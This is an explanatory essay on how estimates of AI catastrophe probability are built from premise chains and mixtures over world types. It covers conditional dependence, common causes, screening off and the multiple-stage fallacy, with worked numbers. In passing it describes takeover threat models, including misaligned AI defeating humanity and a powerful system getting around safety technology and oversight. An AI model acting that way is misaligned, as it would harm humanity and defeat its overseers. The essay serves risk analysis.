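# Residual Dependence Within World Types in Mixture Estimates of AI Doom

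## How a mixture estimate of AI doom is built

An estimate of AI doom, often written p(doom), is an estimated probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction or the permanent loss of people's control over their future. Estimators cannot calculate this probability from past frequencies because such a catastrophe has never happened, so they break the question into smaller ones and combine the answers by arithmetic.

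One common method of estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is the premise chain, in which the estimator lists the failure steps, the things that must all go wrong for catastrophe to follow, and multiplies their probabilities. Another is the mixture estimate, in which the estimator sorts possible futures into world types, classes of futures that share some feature such as how hard it is to give an AI system safe goals. The estimator judges the probability of catastrophe in each world type, multiplies it by the probability of that world type (its weight), and adds the results. Some estimates combine the methods by using a short premise chain within every world type.

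### A premise chain with four layers

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a compact premise chain. They picture four layers of protection, stacked like slices of Swiss cheese:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems appear, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
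- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any powerful system that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if any one of the four layers works, so doom requires all four to fail. Their definition of doom includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of human autonomy. It excludes a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

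They explain the calculation with four coins, each with its own bias. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives and the flipping stops. If it lands tails, humanity must flip the second coin, and so on down to the fourth. The probability of doom is the product of the four coins' chances of tails, each conditional on humanity having to flip that coin.

Cappelen and colleagues then consider several imaginary estimators. They list the chance that each layer works. Subtracting that chance from one gives the chance that the layer fails, and these failure chances are the numbers to multiply.

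| Estimator | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6561 |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the chance that each layer fails, and by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of doom. The paper mistakenly describes 6,561 as the ratio between their chances of survival, which are 0.9999 and 0.3439 and differ only by a factor of about three. The paper makes another error with a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. It puts the resulting chance of doom at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower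 end should be about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

Neither slip affects the main argument that a very low estimate requires a lot of confidence. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity still needs to be 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to bring doom down to 5%, since 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

### The chain rule

The coins illustrate the chain rule of probability. Let F1 to F4 stand for the failures of the four layers in the order above, and let P(F2 | F1) be the probability that the second layer fails given that the first has failed. Then

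P(F1 and F2 and F3 and F4) = P(F1) × P(F2 | F1) × P(F3 | F1, F2) × P(F4 | F1, F2, F3).

This identity follows from applying the definition of conditional probability, P(F2 | F1) = P(F1 and F2) / P(F1), three times. It is exact whether the layers fail independently or a single hidden fault causes all four to fail, provided that each factor is conditional on all the earlier failures.

The estimate can be wrong if its last factor is P(F4), the chance that oversight fails across all futures, instead of P(F4 | F1, F2, F3). For example, suppose alignment and oversight each fail with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 0.25 probability that both fail. But if oversight fails in 80% of the futures where alignment fails and 20% of those where it holds, oversight still fails half the time overall, and the probability that both fail is 0.4.

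A footnote in *AI Survival Stories* gives a simpler example, in which a castaway hopes for a boat from either of two companies. To work out the chance of rescue, the castaway needs to know the chance that company 2 sends a boat when company 1 does not. How often company 2 sends a boat overall could be a poor estimate of that chance, because a storm might well keep both fleets in port.

Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to their survival stories "structurally independent", but they also say that humanity's prospects depend on whether the weaknesses in the four layers are independent, and they later grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Most safety techniques depend on fallible bottlenecks, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, but survival over thousands of years requires near-perfect reliability. This is a problem for both oversight and alignment.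 Strategic conflict between AI systems and humanity also makes the systems harder to align and control.

The method can account for all this, because the fourth factor already assumes that alignment has failed. It is unclear whether people make that assumption when they fill in the factor. Someone who treated the four factors as independent could also produce the table's uniform rows, which have 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 in every column.

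### From a chain to a mixture

Consider somebody who cannot decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist and gives each an even chance of being right. One tempting move is to average layer by layer. Each layer then fails with probability 0.5, and doom comes out at 0.0625, the moderate optimist's answer. But this person does not believe in four fair coins. They believe that either all four layers are sound or all four are leaky, and that they do not know which. The average that fits this belief is

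0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.6561 = 0.3281,

more than five times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer when the person applies it properly. The first layer fails with probability 0.5. Its failure is evidence that the layers are leaky, so the probability that the second fails rises to 0.82, and the third and fourth factors come to about 0.89 and 0.90. The product is again 0.328. The mixture has the practical advantage that nobody has to work out those rising conditional probabilities in their head.

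The general formula is the law of total probability. With D for doom and w for a world type,

P(D) = sum over w of P(w) × P(D | w).

The law of total probability requires that every possible future belong to exactly one world type and that doom, D, mean the same event in all of them. The probability of being in world type w and meeting doom there is P(w) × P(D | w), and adding these products over all world types counts every case of doom once. The law does not require failure steps to be independent, because failure steps do not appear in it.

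For the same reason, the law doesn't specify how to estimate P(D | w). An estimator can imagine the world type and judge directly how likely catastrophe is there, or can break the catastrophe into failure steps and multiply their probabilities within the world type. Multiplying them assumes that the steps are independent within that world type, an assumption that direct judgement doesn't require.

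### Risk judged directly, by political will

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by how much political will there is to prevent a takeover by misaligned AI and how much time this gives for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years of slow, controlled development. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D has very little institutional support, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E has almost no dedicated safety effort.

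Greenblatt assigns each plan a single takeover risk, from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, gets about 45%. An overall estimate is a weighted average of these risks. If, for illustration, Plan A gets 10% of the weight, Plan D 60% and Plan E 30%, with B and C ignored, the total is 0.007 + 0.27 + 0.225, or about 50%. Moving one percentage point of weight from Plan E to Plan A lowers the total by 0.68 percentage points. Any weighting of these three plans gives a total between 7% and 75%.

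That sum does not require alignment and oversight to fail independently. If they tend to fail together under Plan D, the 45% should already reflect that, but a reader can't check whether it does from a single number. Direct judgements also change. Greenblatt later raised his figure for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D near 45%, which cuts the estimated benefit of moving from D to A from 38 percentage points to 26.

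A second set of numbers for Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped to write. It describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and its authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cites a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying the first number, a weight, by the second, a directly judged risk, gives this world type a contribution to total doom of 0.75 to 3 percentage points, so nearly all of a large overall estimate would have to come from the other world types.

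The same scenario also shows how failure steps turn up inside a world type. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the scenario's team puts the chance that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040 at about 50%, and the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected at about 10%. If Kokotajlo's 15% includes deals that later collapse, the risk after a collapse can be at most 30%, because 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. That looks low next to 45% for Plan D, and lower still if Tom Davidson is right that a race after a broken deal would be more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes his warning, but the reviewer is not convinced, since knowledge of how to align AI would have grown in the meantime. Perhaps many of the collapses would be late or partial, or perhaps the 15% is meant only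 for a deal that holds. Plan A with a deal that may collapse and Plan A with a deal that holds are different world types, and an estimator has to choose between them before the risk has a definite meaning.

### Sorting by the difficulty of alignment

An estimator can also sort futures by the technical difficulty of aligning advanced AI, rather than by political will. Anthropic did this in 2023 when it set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic one, alignment is essentially unsolvable, and the sensible course is not to build such systems.

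The two ways of sorting cut across each other. Plan D could happen in a future where alignment is easy or in one where it is hopeless. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that opinions about the difficulty range widely, and expects at least half of the criticism of the plan to come from people who find alignment much harder or much easier than the plan's authors do. So a risk sorted by political will is itself an average over difficulty. With h for a level of difficulty,

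P(D | Plan D) = sum over h of P(h | Plan D) × P(D | Plan D, h).

One person might think that every Plan D future carries a risk of 45%. Another might think that the risk is 5% in the half where alignment is easy and 85% in the half where it is hard. Both report 45%, and as long as they report it directly, the mixture comes out the same. An estimator who instead calculates a plan's risk by averaging over easy and hard alignment cannot assume that the overall weights apply within that plan. Governments may be more likely to sign a deal if they see mounting evidence that alignment is hard, which would make hard alignment more common in Plan A futures than in futures generally.

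### Risk multiplied from steps

For an estimator who multiplies steps, the difference between those two people matters a great deal. The chain rule still holds inside a world type, and for two steps it reads

P(F1 and F2 | w) = P(F1 | w) × P(F2 | F1, w).

The usual shortcut replaces the last factor with P(F2 | w), the probability that the second step fails in that world type regardless of whether the first failed. The shortcut is correct when the steps are conditionally independent, meaning that within that world type, learning that one failed does not change the probability that the other fails.

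Suppose alignment fails with probability 0.8 and oversight with probability 0.5 in some world type. The shortcut of multiplying the two gives a 0.4 probability that both fail. If oversight fails in 60% of the cases in which alignment has failed, the correct probability is 0.48. Without any information about dependence, we can conclude only that it is between 0.3 and 0.5.

With more than two steps, checking that each pair is independent is not enough to justify multiplying all the probabilities. Suppose two steps fail independently, each with probability 0.5, and a third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both hold. Any two of the three are independent, but all three fail with probability 0.25, twice the 0.125 that multiplication gives, because the third always fails when the first two do.

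A chain of probabilities is still open to the multiple-stage fallacy even when it is short or sits inside a world type. In this fallacy, people understate the later factors because they don't fully suppose that the earlier steps have failed. Sorting futures by difficulty or by political will holds one feature steady and lets everything else vary, so even within a single world type, learning that alignment has failed may still change the probability that oversight fails too.

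## What conditioning on a world type removes and what it leaves

Two failure steps can be correlated because both are more likely to fail in some world types than in others, or because something links them within a single world type. Conditioning on the world type removes the first source of correlation and leaves the second, which is called residual dependence. The law of total covariance separates the two exactly, so it can show how wrong a mixture estimate can be when the estimator multiplies the steps' probabilities within each world type.

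### The law of total covariance

Covariance measures how far two steps depart from independence. For steps that either fail or hold, it is

Cov(F1, F2) = P(F1 and F2) − P(F1) × P(F2).

The residual dependence within a world type is zero when the steps are independent, positive when they fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities, and negative when they fail together less often.

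Let a(w) and b(w) be the probabilities that the two steps fail in world type w, and let c(w) be their covariance there. By the definition of covariance,

P(F1 and F2 | w) = a(w) × b(w) + c(w).

Averaging both sides over the world types, each with its weight, gives

P(F1 and F2) = average of a × b + average of c.

The overall probabilities of the two steps are the averages of a and b. Subtracting their product from both sides gives the law:

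Cov(F1, F2) = average of c + [average of a × b − (average of a) × (average of b)].

The bracketed term is the covariance of the step probabilities across world types, called the between-world dependence. The average of c(w) across world types is the residual dependence. Someone who multiplies the step probabilities within each world type assumes every c(w) is zero, and so includes only the between-world dependence.

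Suppose two steps each fail with probability 0.1 in easy worlds and 0.9 in hard ones, and the two kinds of world have equal weights. Each step then fails half the time overall. The product of the two failure probabilities, a × b, averages (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41, so the between-world part is 0.41 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16. In easy worlds each step fails 10% of the time, so both can fail together at most 10% of the time, and the residual covariance c is at most 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. In hard worlds it is at most 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The residual part could therefore be as large as 0.09, in addition to the 0.16.

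If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the between-world part falls to 0.04 and the residual part can be as large as 0.21. In both cases the two figures add up to 0.25, the largest covariance possible for two steps that each fail half the time, so a bigger difference between the worlds leaves less room for positive dependence within them.

Covariance applies to pairs of steps, but the same calculation extends to the joint failure of any number of steps. In each world type, the excess is the true probability that all the steps fail minus the product of their separate failure probabilities. The error of the mixture is the weighted average of these excesses.

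### How far four steps can stray

In another example, four steps each fail with probability 0.1 in easy worlds and 0.9 in hard ones, and the two world types again have equal weights. This is the earlier case of the person torn between the strong optimist and the pessimist, where multiplying the averages gave 0.0625 and the mixture gave 0.328.

The dependence-free bounds limit how wrong 0.328 can be. All four steps cannot fail more often than the least likely of them does, so joint failure has a probability of at most 0.1 in the easy world and 0.9 in the hard one. For the lower bound, consider how often at least one step holds. That probability cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of holding. In the hard world each step holds with probability 0.1, the sum is 0.4, and all four must fail at least 60% of the time. In the easy world the chances of holding add up to 3.6, which rules nothing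 out, so the lower bound is zero. Averaging over the two worlds gives

lower bound = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

upper bound = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50.

Without world types, four steps that each fail half the time could all fail together with any probability from 0 to 0.50. Sorting the futures into world types has raised the lower bound to 0.30 and left the upper bound at 0.50.

With 0.3 and 0.7, sorting by world type doesn't narrow the bounds. Even in the hard world, the four chances of holding add up to 1.2, so the lower bound is zero, and the overall range is again 0 to 0.50. If the steps are independent within each world, the mixture gives 0.124, about twice the 0.0625 from multiplying averages, but the independence assumption is the only reason to choose that figure over any other in the range.

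| Step fails in easy / hard worlds | Mixture with independent steps | Dependence-free bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.480 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.407 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.328 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.124 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 to 0.50 |

Conditioning on a world type limits the error only when the steps within each world are nearly certain to fail or nearly certain to hold. This requirement gets stricter with longer chains. With four steps, the lower bound in a world type is above zero only if the steps' average probability of failure there is above 0.75, and with ten steps the threshold is 0.90.

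Multiplying probabilities within one world type can give a result that is too high or too low. Suppose somebody took some of the numbers that Cappelen and colleagues give their imaginary estimators, which are conditional on the earlier failures, and used them as unconditional probabilities within one world type. The alignment fan's 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 multiply to 0.216, but the true joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The cultural plateau fan's 0.95, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 multiply to 0.479, with a possible range of 0.35 to 0.7.

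The possible errors are also lopsided. In the 0.1 and 0.9 example, the true probability can be 0.172 higher than the mixture estimate but only 0.028 lower. Multiplying small probabilities gives a result close to the lower bound of zero, so nearly the whole range of possible true values lies above that result.

### A rare common cause in the easy world

The bounds describe the worst that dependence could do. A milder case is a common cause, a single condition that makes all four steps fail together. Suppose it occurs in the easy world with probability q = 0.02. To keep each step's overall probability of failing there at p = 0.1, the steps must fail less often when the common cause is absent. Call that lower probability r. Then

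q + (1 − q) × r = p, so r = (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.0816.

If the steps are independent when the common cause is absent, the probability that all four fail is

q + (1 − q) × r⁴ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0000444 = 0.02004.

Under independence, the probability of joint failure in the easy world was 0.0001. It is now 200 times as high, although no single step is more likely to fail. An estimator who checked the four step probabilities one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. Checking pairs would not cause much concern, because the correlation between any two steps is only about 0.18.

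Safety engineers use a similar calculation. The textbook *Risk Assessment* mentions that the industrial standard IEC 61508 uses the beta-factor model for common-cause failures. The model assumes that a fixed fraction of each component's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable all the components at once. If beta is 0.2 and each component has a failure probability of 0.1, common causes contribute 0.02 to the probability that all the components fail, however many backups engineers add.

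Calling the steps in this easy world almost independent would also be misleading, although it is true in one sense. *Hidden independence in unstructured probabilistic models* (2020) shows how to split any joint distribution of two-valued variables into a part in which they are independent, made as large as possible, and a remainder. Here the independent part covers at least 98% of the probability, but the 2% in which the common cause occurs contains 99.8% of the cases in which all four steps fail.

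How much the common cause changes the overall estimate depends on the weights. At equal weights, the estimate rises only from 0.328 to 0.338, because the hard world accounts for almost all of it. When easy worlds have a weight of 0.95, the estimate rises from 0.033 to 0.052.

| Weight of easy worlds | Total with independent steps | Total with the common cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.328 | 0.338 | 1.03 |
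| 0.80 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.0067 | 0.0264 | 3.96 |

The same common cause in the hard world, again with each step's probability unchanged, would raise joint failure there only from 0.656 to 0.657. Residual dependence therefore matters mostly for people who report a low estimate because they think most worlds are easy. Their estimate relies on the product of several small probabilities, which is the number a common cause changes most. Anyone who thinks hard worlds are as likely as easy ones gets a high estimate with or without residual dependence. With a weight of 0.95 on easy worlds, the bounds that assume nothing about dependence within world types run from 0.03 to 0.14, so the estimate of 0.033 could be too low by a factor of more than four.

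### Screening off

Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956) gives the classic philosophical account of when fixing one condition makes two events independent. Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, they have an earlier common cause. He also held that the events are independent both when that cause is present and when it is absent. In his phrase, the cause "screens off" one event from the other.

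The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady often eat at the same restaurant, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others. Overall, each is ill on 17% of nights, so if their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights. In fact, both are ill on 7.3% of nights (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01). All of the correlation comes from the food, so once we know whether it was tainted, the leading man's illness is no further evidence about the leading lady's.

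An estimator who multiplies the probabilities of failure steps within a world type assumes that the world type accounts for the dependence between them, as the food does for the two actors' illnesses. The simplest way this can fail is through another common cause. Suppose that on nights when the food is fine, half of each actor's 10% risk comes from a flu that always infects both together. Each actor is still ill on 10% of those nights, but both are ill on about 5.3% of them, whereas multiplying gives 1%. Knowing about the food no longer makes the two illnesses independent, and one would have to know about the flu as well.

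This is what normally happens when the world type leaves out one of the causes. Sober (2013), in *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness*, proves that, in a rather general setting, if several causes taken together screen off two events, then each of those causes taken alone must fail to do so. The law of total covariance gives a quick proof for two causes that are each either present or absent. Fix one of them, and let d be the probability that the other is present. If the two together screen off the steps, the covariance that remains is

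d × (1 − d) × (change in the first step's probability) × (change in the second step's probability),

where both changes are the effect of the second cause. This is zero only if the second cause is certain to be present, certain to be absent, or irrelevant to one of the steps. There are exceptions when causes affect different events in less orderly ways, because positive and negative contributions can then cancel. But an estimator would need luck for that to happen.

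A world type can also identify the right cause but divide it too coarsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a common cause with many possible values may screen off two events at each value but not once those values are grouped together. "Easy" and "hard" are such groups, since alignment could have many degrees of difficulty. Suppose the easy world consists of two equally likely cases, in which each step fails with probability 0 and 0.2, and the hard world consists of two equally likely cases with 0.8 and 1. The step probabilities still average 0.1 and 0.9, but the true chance that all four steps fail is 0.0008 in the easy world instead of 0.0001, and 0.705 in the hard world instead of 0.656. The total is 0.353 instead of 0.328. The estimate is too low only because it uses two levels of difficulty where four were needed.

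Conditioning on every common cause can still leave two steps correlated, because Reichenbach's principle also allows for correlations in which one event causes the other. A world type fixed beforehand removes these only if it already determines how one of the two events turns out. If the failure of one step makes the next more likely to fail, the estimator still needs the conditional probability from the chain rule within each world type.

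The steps also have to be distinct events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dart that lands at random on a board with one region drawn inside another. A hit on the inner region is always a hit on the outer one, so the two hits are correlated, but only because of how the regions are drawn. Failure steps can overlap in the same way. If "oversight fails" means that a system with the goal of destroying humanity escapes detection, then oversight can fail only where alignment has failed, and multiplying the overall probabilities of the two would count the alignment failure twice.

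The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a chemical factory whose process works at random 80% of the time and releases a pollutant whenever it works. The process causes both the chemical and the pollutant, but they appear together 80% of the time, rather than the 64% that independence would require. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has found such a factory. Even if none exists, the example shows that Reichenbach's principle is an assumption about how causes work, not a theorem of probability.

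Screening off is not a test for causes either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that some common causes fail to screen off their effects, and that some things that screen off two events are not common causes of them. For example, if one event leads to another through an intermediate event, the intermediate event may screen off the first from the last.

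### Dependence that the sorting creates

Sorting by world type can remove some of the dependence between steps, but it can also create dependence between steps that were independent. This happens when the feature that defines the world type is an effect of both steps rather than a cause. Causal modellers call such a shared effect a collider, because the causal arrows from the two steps meet there.

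Suppose that two steps fail independently with probability 0.2 each, that a public scandal breaks out exactly when at least one of them fails, and that an estimator sorts futures by whether there is a scandal. Scandal worlds have a weight of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. In those worlds each step fails with probability 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.556, and multiplying gives 0.309 for both failing. The true probability is (0.2 × 0.2) / 0.36 = 0.111. The steps are strongly negatively dependent in scandal worlds, because if one step held, the other must have failed.

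Since neither step fails in a quiet world, the mixture with independent steps gives 0.36 × 0.309 = 0.111, almost three times the correct 0.04, which multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 gives directly. By the law of total covariance, the sorting splits the total covariance of zero into a between-world part of +0.071 and a residual part of −0.071, and the estimator keeps only the between-world part.

Conditioning on other shared effects creates positive dependence. Two fair coin flips are independent, but among the cases where they land on the same side, each result determines the other.

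World types defined by political will, like Greenblatt's plans, seem especially prone to this problem. Governments might cooperate because there is strong evidence that alignment is hard, or because an accident has frightened them. Even if alignment difficulty and accidents were independent overall, they would be dependent among the futures in which governments cooperate. An estimator who learned that alignment was easy in such a future would have more reason to think an accident had happened. World types defined by technical difficulty are less prone to this problem, because that difficulty is more plausibly fixed before anyone succeeds or fails.

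Negative dependence can also be causal. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an AI accident may raise the chance that humanity bans research into more capable systems. In their example, a safety technology prevents a powerful system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a much more capable system gets around the technology and destroys humanity.

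In a world type like this, the product of the step probabilities is too high. Suppose that early safety technology fails half the time, and that attempts at a ban fail in 95% of the cases where the technology works and 65% of the cases where it doesn't. Attempts at a ban then fail 80% of the time overall. Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 that both fail, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325.

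Negative dependence is more limited than positive dependence, especially when there are several steps. In the easy world, two steps that each fail with probability 0.1 can have a covariance as high as 0.09 but no lower than −0.01. Three steps cannot all be opposites of one another. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, prove that if three two-valued variables are each equally likely to take either value, their three pairwise correlations must add up to at least −1. The average correlation can therefore be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/3, so an estimator cannot consistently give all three pairs a correlation of −0.5.

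Some mixtures also cannot represent negative dependence. If two steps are equally likely to fail within each world type, and the estimator treats them as independent there, their overall covariance is the variance of that shared probability across world types, which cannot be negative. This agrees with a theorem of Suppes and Zanotti, restated in *A collection of probabilistic hidden variable theorems and counterexamples*, that under such a symmetry condition, a hidden variable that makes two events independent exists only if their correlation is zero or positive. Any mixture that gives all its steps one probability in easy worlds and another in hard ones, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.9, can only push the total above the product of the averages.

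### A division that always works

Despite all these ways for independence to fail, a suitable set of world types always exists for anyone whose probabilities for the failure steps are coherent, because such a person has a joint distribution for those steps. Suppes and Zanotti proved that, for any finite number of two-valued variables, there is a further variable that makes them all conditionally independent if and only if they have a joint probability distribution.

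One direction is easy to prove. If the steps are independent given some hidden variable, we get a joint distribution by multiplying the step probabilities at each value of that variable and averaging the products.

In the other direction, Suppes and Zanotti construct the hidden variable. They divide the space of possibilities into cells, one for each combination of outcomes. Two steps give four cells: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, and neither fails. With n steps there are 2ⁿ cells, so four steps give 16. The hidden variable is the cell the world is in. Inside a cell, every step has a probability of failing of either 0 or 1, so learning the outcome of one step doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and multiplying the steps' probabilities is always correct.

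This does little to help estimate the probability of doom. Doom requires all four steps to fail, which happens in exactly one of the 16 cells. The probability of doom is 1 in that cell and 0 in the other 15, so the mixture estimate equals that cell's weight. But that weight is the probability that all four steps fail, which is the quantity we were trying to estimate, so removing the residual dependence this way moves the whole problem into the weights.

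Suppes and Zanotti write that the "artificial character" of their construction severely limits its scientific interest, and that the mere existence of a common cause in theory is "often of no interest". They prefer causes that leave the outcomes partly to chance, and end their paper with an example of one. In *Probabilistic causality in space and time* (1988), Suppes again stresses that the cause in the theorem can be deterministic, leaving no variance in any of the outcomes.

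Less extreme divisions are sometimes enough, but not always. If exactly one of two steps always fails, any hidden variable that makes them independent must determine both outcomes, a result that appears in *Causality and symmetry*. The number of failures is always one, so its variance is zero. When the steps are independent, that variance is the sum of their separate variances, which can be zero only if both are zero.

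A formula in Montúfar (2010), *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces*, implies that 2ⁿ⁻¹ world types with independent steps are enough to reproduce any joint distribution of n two-valued variables. Four steps therefore need at most eight world types, half the number in the construction by Suppes and Zanotti. One way to get eight is to let each world type fix the outcomes of the first three steps and leave the fourth uncertain. The steps are then independent within each world type because only the fourth can vary.

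Some distributions need all of these world types. Three steps need at most four world types, and the earlier example, in which the third step fails exactly when the first two both fail or both hold, needs all four. It has four possible outcomes, any two of which differ in two steps. If a world type with independent steps contained two of these outcomes, it would also contain outcomes that combine step results from both, and those never happen. So each world type can contain only one outcome.

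Two world types, such as easy and hard, cannot reproduce every pattern of dependence among four steps. A joint distribution over the 16 possible outcomes has 15 free probabilities, while a mixture of two world types with independent steps within each type has only nine free numbers, one weight and eight step probabilities. In the philosophy of physics, *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) similarly distinguishes a separate common cause for each correlation from a single common cause for all of them. Separate causes can always be supplied in theory, but a single present-or-absent cause that accounts for every correlation may not exist. Suppes and Zanotti can use a single variable for all the steps only because they let it take many values.

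Nobody can refute the claim that some hidden condition explains a correlation, because one can always add such a condition to the model. *On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* proves that one can extend any ordinary probability model to include a common cause for each correlation in any finite set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Reichenbach's principle is not falsifiable unless a common cause must do more than have the right probabilities. An estimator therefore can't justify multiplication by saying that the steps must be independent given *some* description of the world, and has to show that they are independent given the world types in the estimate.

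Dividing worlds more finely can still help. Going from two levels of difficulty to four corrected the estimate from 0.328 to 0.353, and an estimator might be able to judge the weights of four levels from what researchers already know about alignment. But finer division does not reduce the residual dependence at every stage, as the scandal worlds showed, and each new world type needs a weight and its own step probabilities. Finer division helps to the extent that the estimator can judge those weights without first judging which steps will fail together.

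With the eight world types described above, the estimator can no longer do this. Seven of them contribute nothing to doom, because at least one of the first three steps holds in each. The eighth contributes its weight times the chance that the fourth step fails there, which is P(F1 and F2 and F3) × P(F4 | F1, F2, F3). This product is the premise chain, and the estimator still has to judge how likely the first three steps are to fail together.

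## How a mixture can hide the errors of a premise chain

Replacing a premise chain with a mixture estimate can correct an error in the chain or only make it harder to find, depending on what the numbers in the chain meant.

In 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer disagreed and put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a detailed critique of the review. While writing it, he talked to the reviewer, who accepted Harms's paraphrase of the five stages behind the number. Each stage is something that might prevent catastrophe, and the percentage assigned to it is conditional on the earlier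 stages not having done so.

| Stage | What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems never reach the point where they could seize power | 10% | 0.9 |
| Default alignment | Ordinary training leaves nearly all such systems aligned | 70% | 0.3 |
| Deliberate alignment | New methods fix what ordinary training did not | 70% | 0.3 |
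| Shutdown | People catch the systems misbehaving, shut them down and ban them | 60% | 0.4 |
| Defeat | Advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026. The total is small mainly because the three middle numbers multiply to 0.036. Even if the first and last numbers were both 1, the total would rise only to 0.036. The simplest approach is therefore to hold 0.9 and 0.8 fixed and examine the middle three.

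### The multiple-stage fallacy

Harms objects that the review commits the multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for a way of making almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

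Following Yudkowsky, Harms divides the fallacy into three parts. First, people don't update enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened. Arbital suggests that imagining four Trump victories moves people much less than watching them happen. Second, people overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth stage. Third, people prefer probabilities near the middle, so the product approaches zero as the list of stages grows.

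That last tendency distorts the estimate even when the steps are independent. Five stages at 90% each multiply to 59%. Someone who thinks an outcome is 90% likely has to put each of five stages at about 98%, and few people are comfortable writing 98% five times. The bias lowers the estimated probability of whichever outcome requires every stage, and that outcome can be survival as well as catastrophe. Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and who gives survival a 99% chance each year because that feels reasonable. Those estimates imply a 63% chance that everyone dies.

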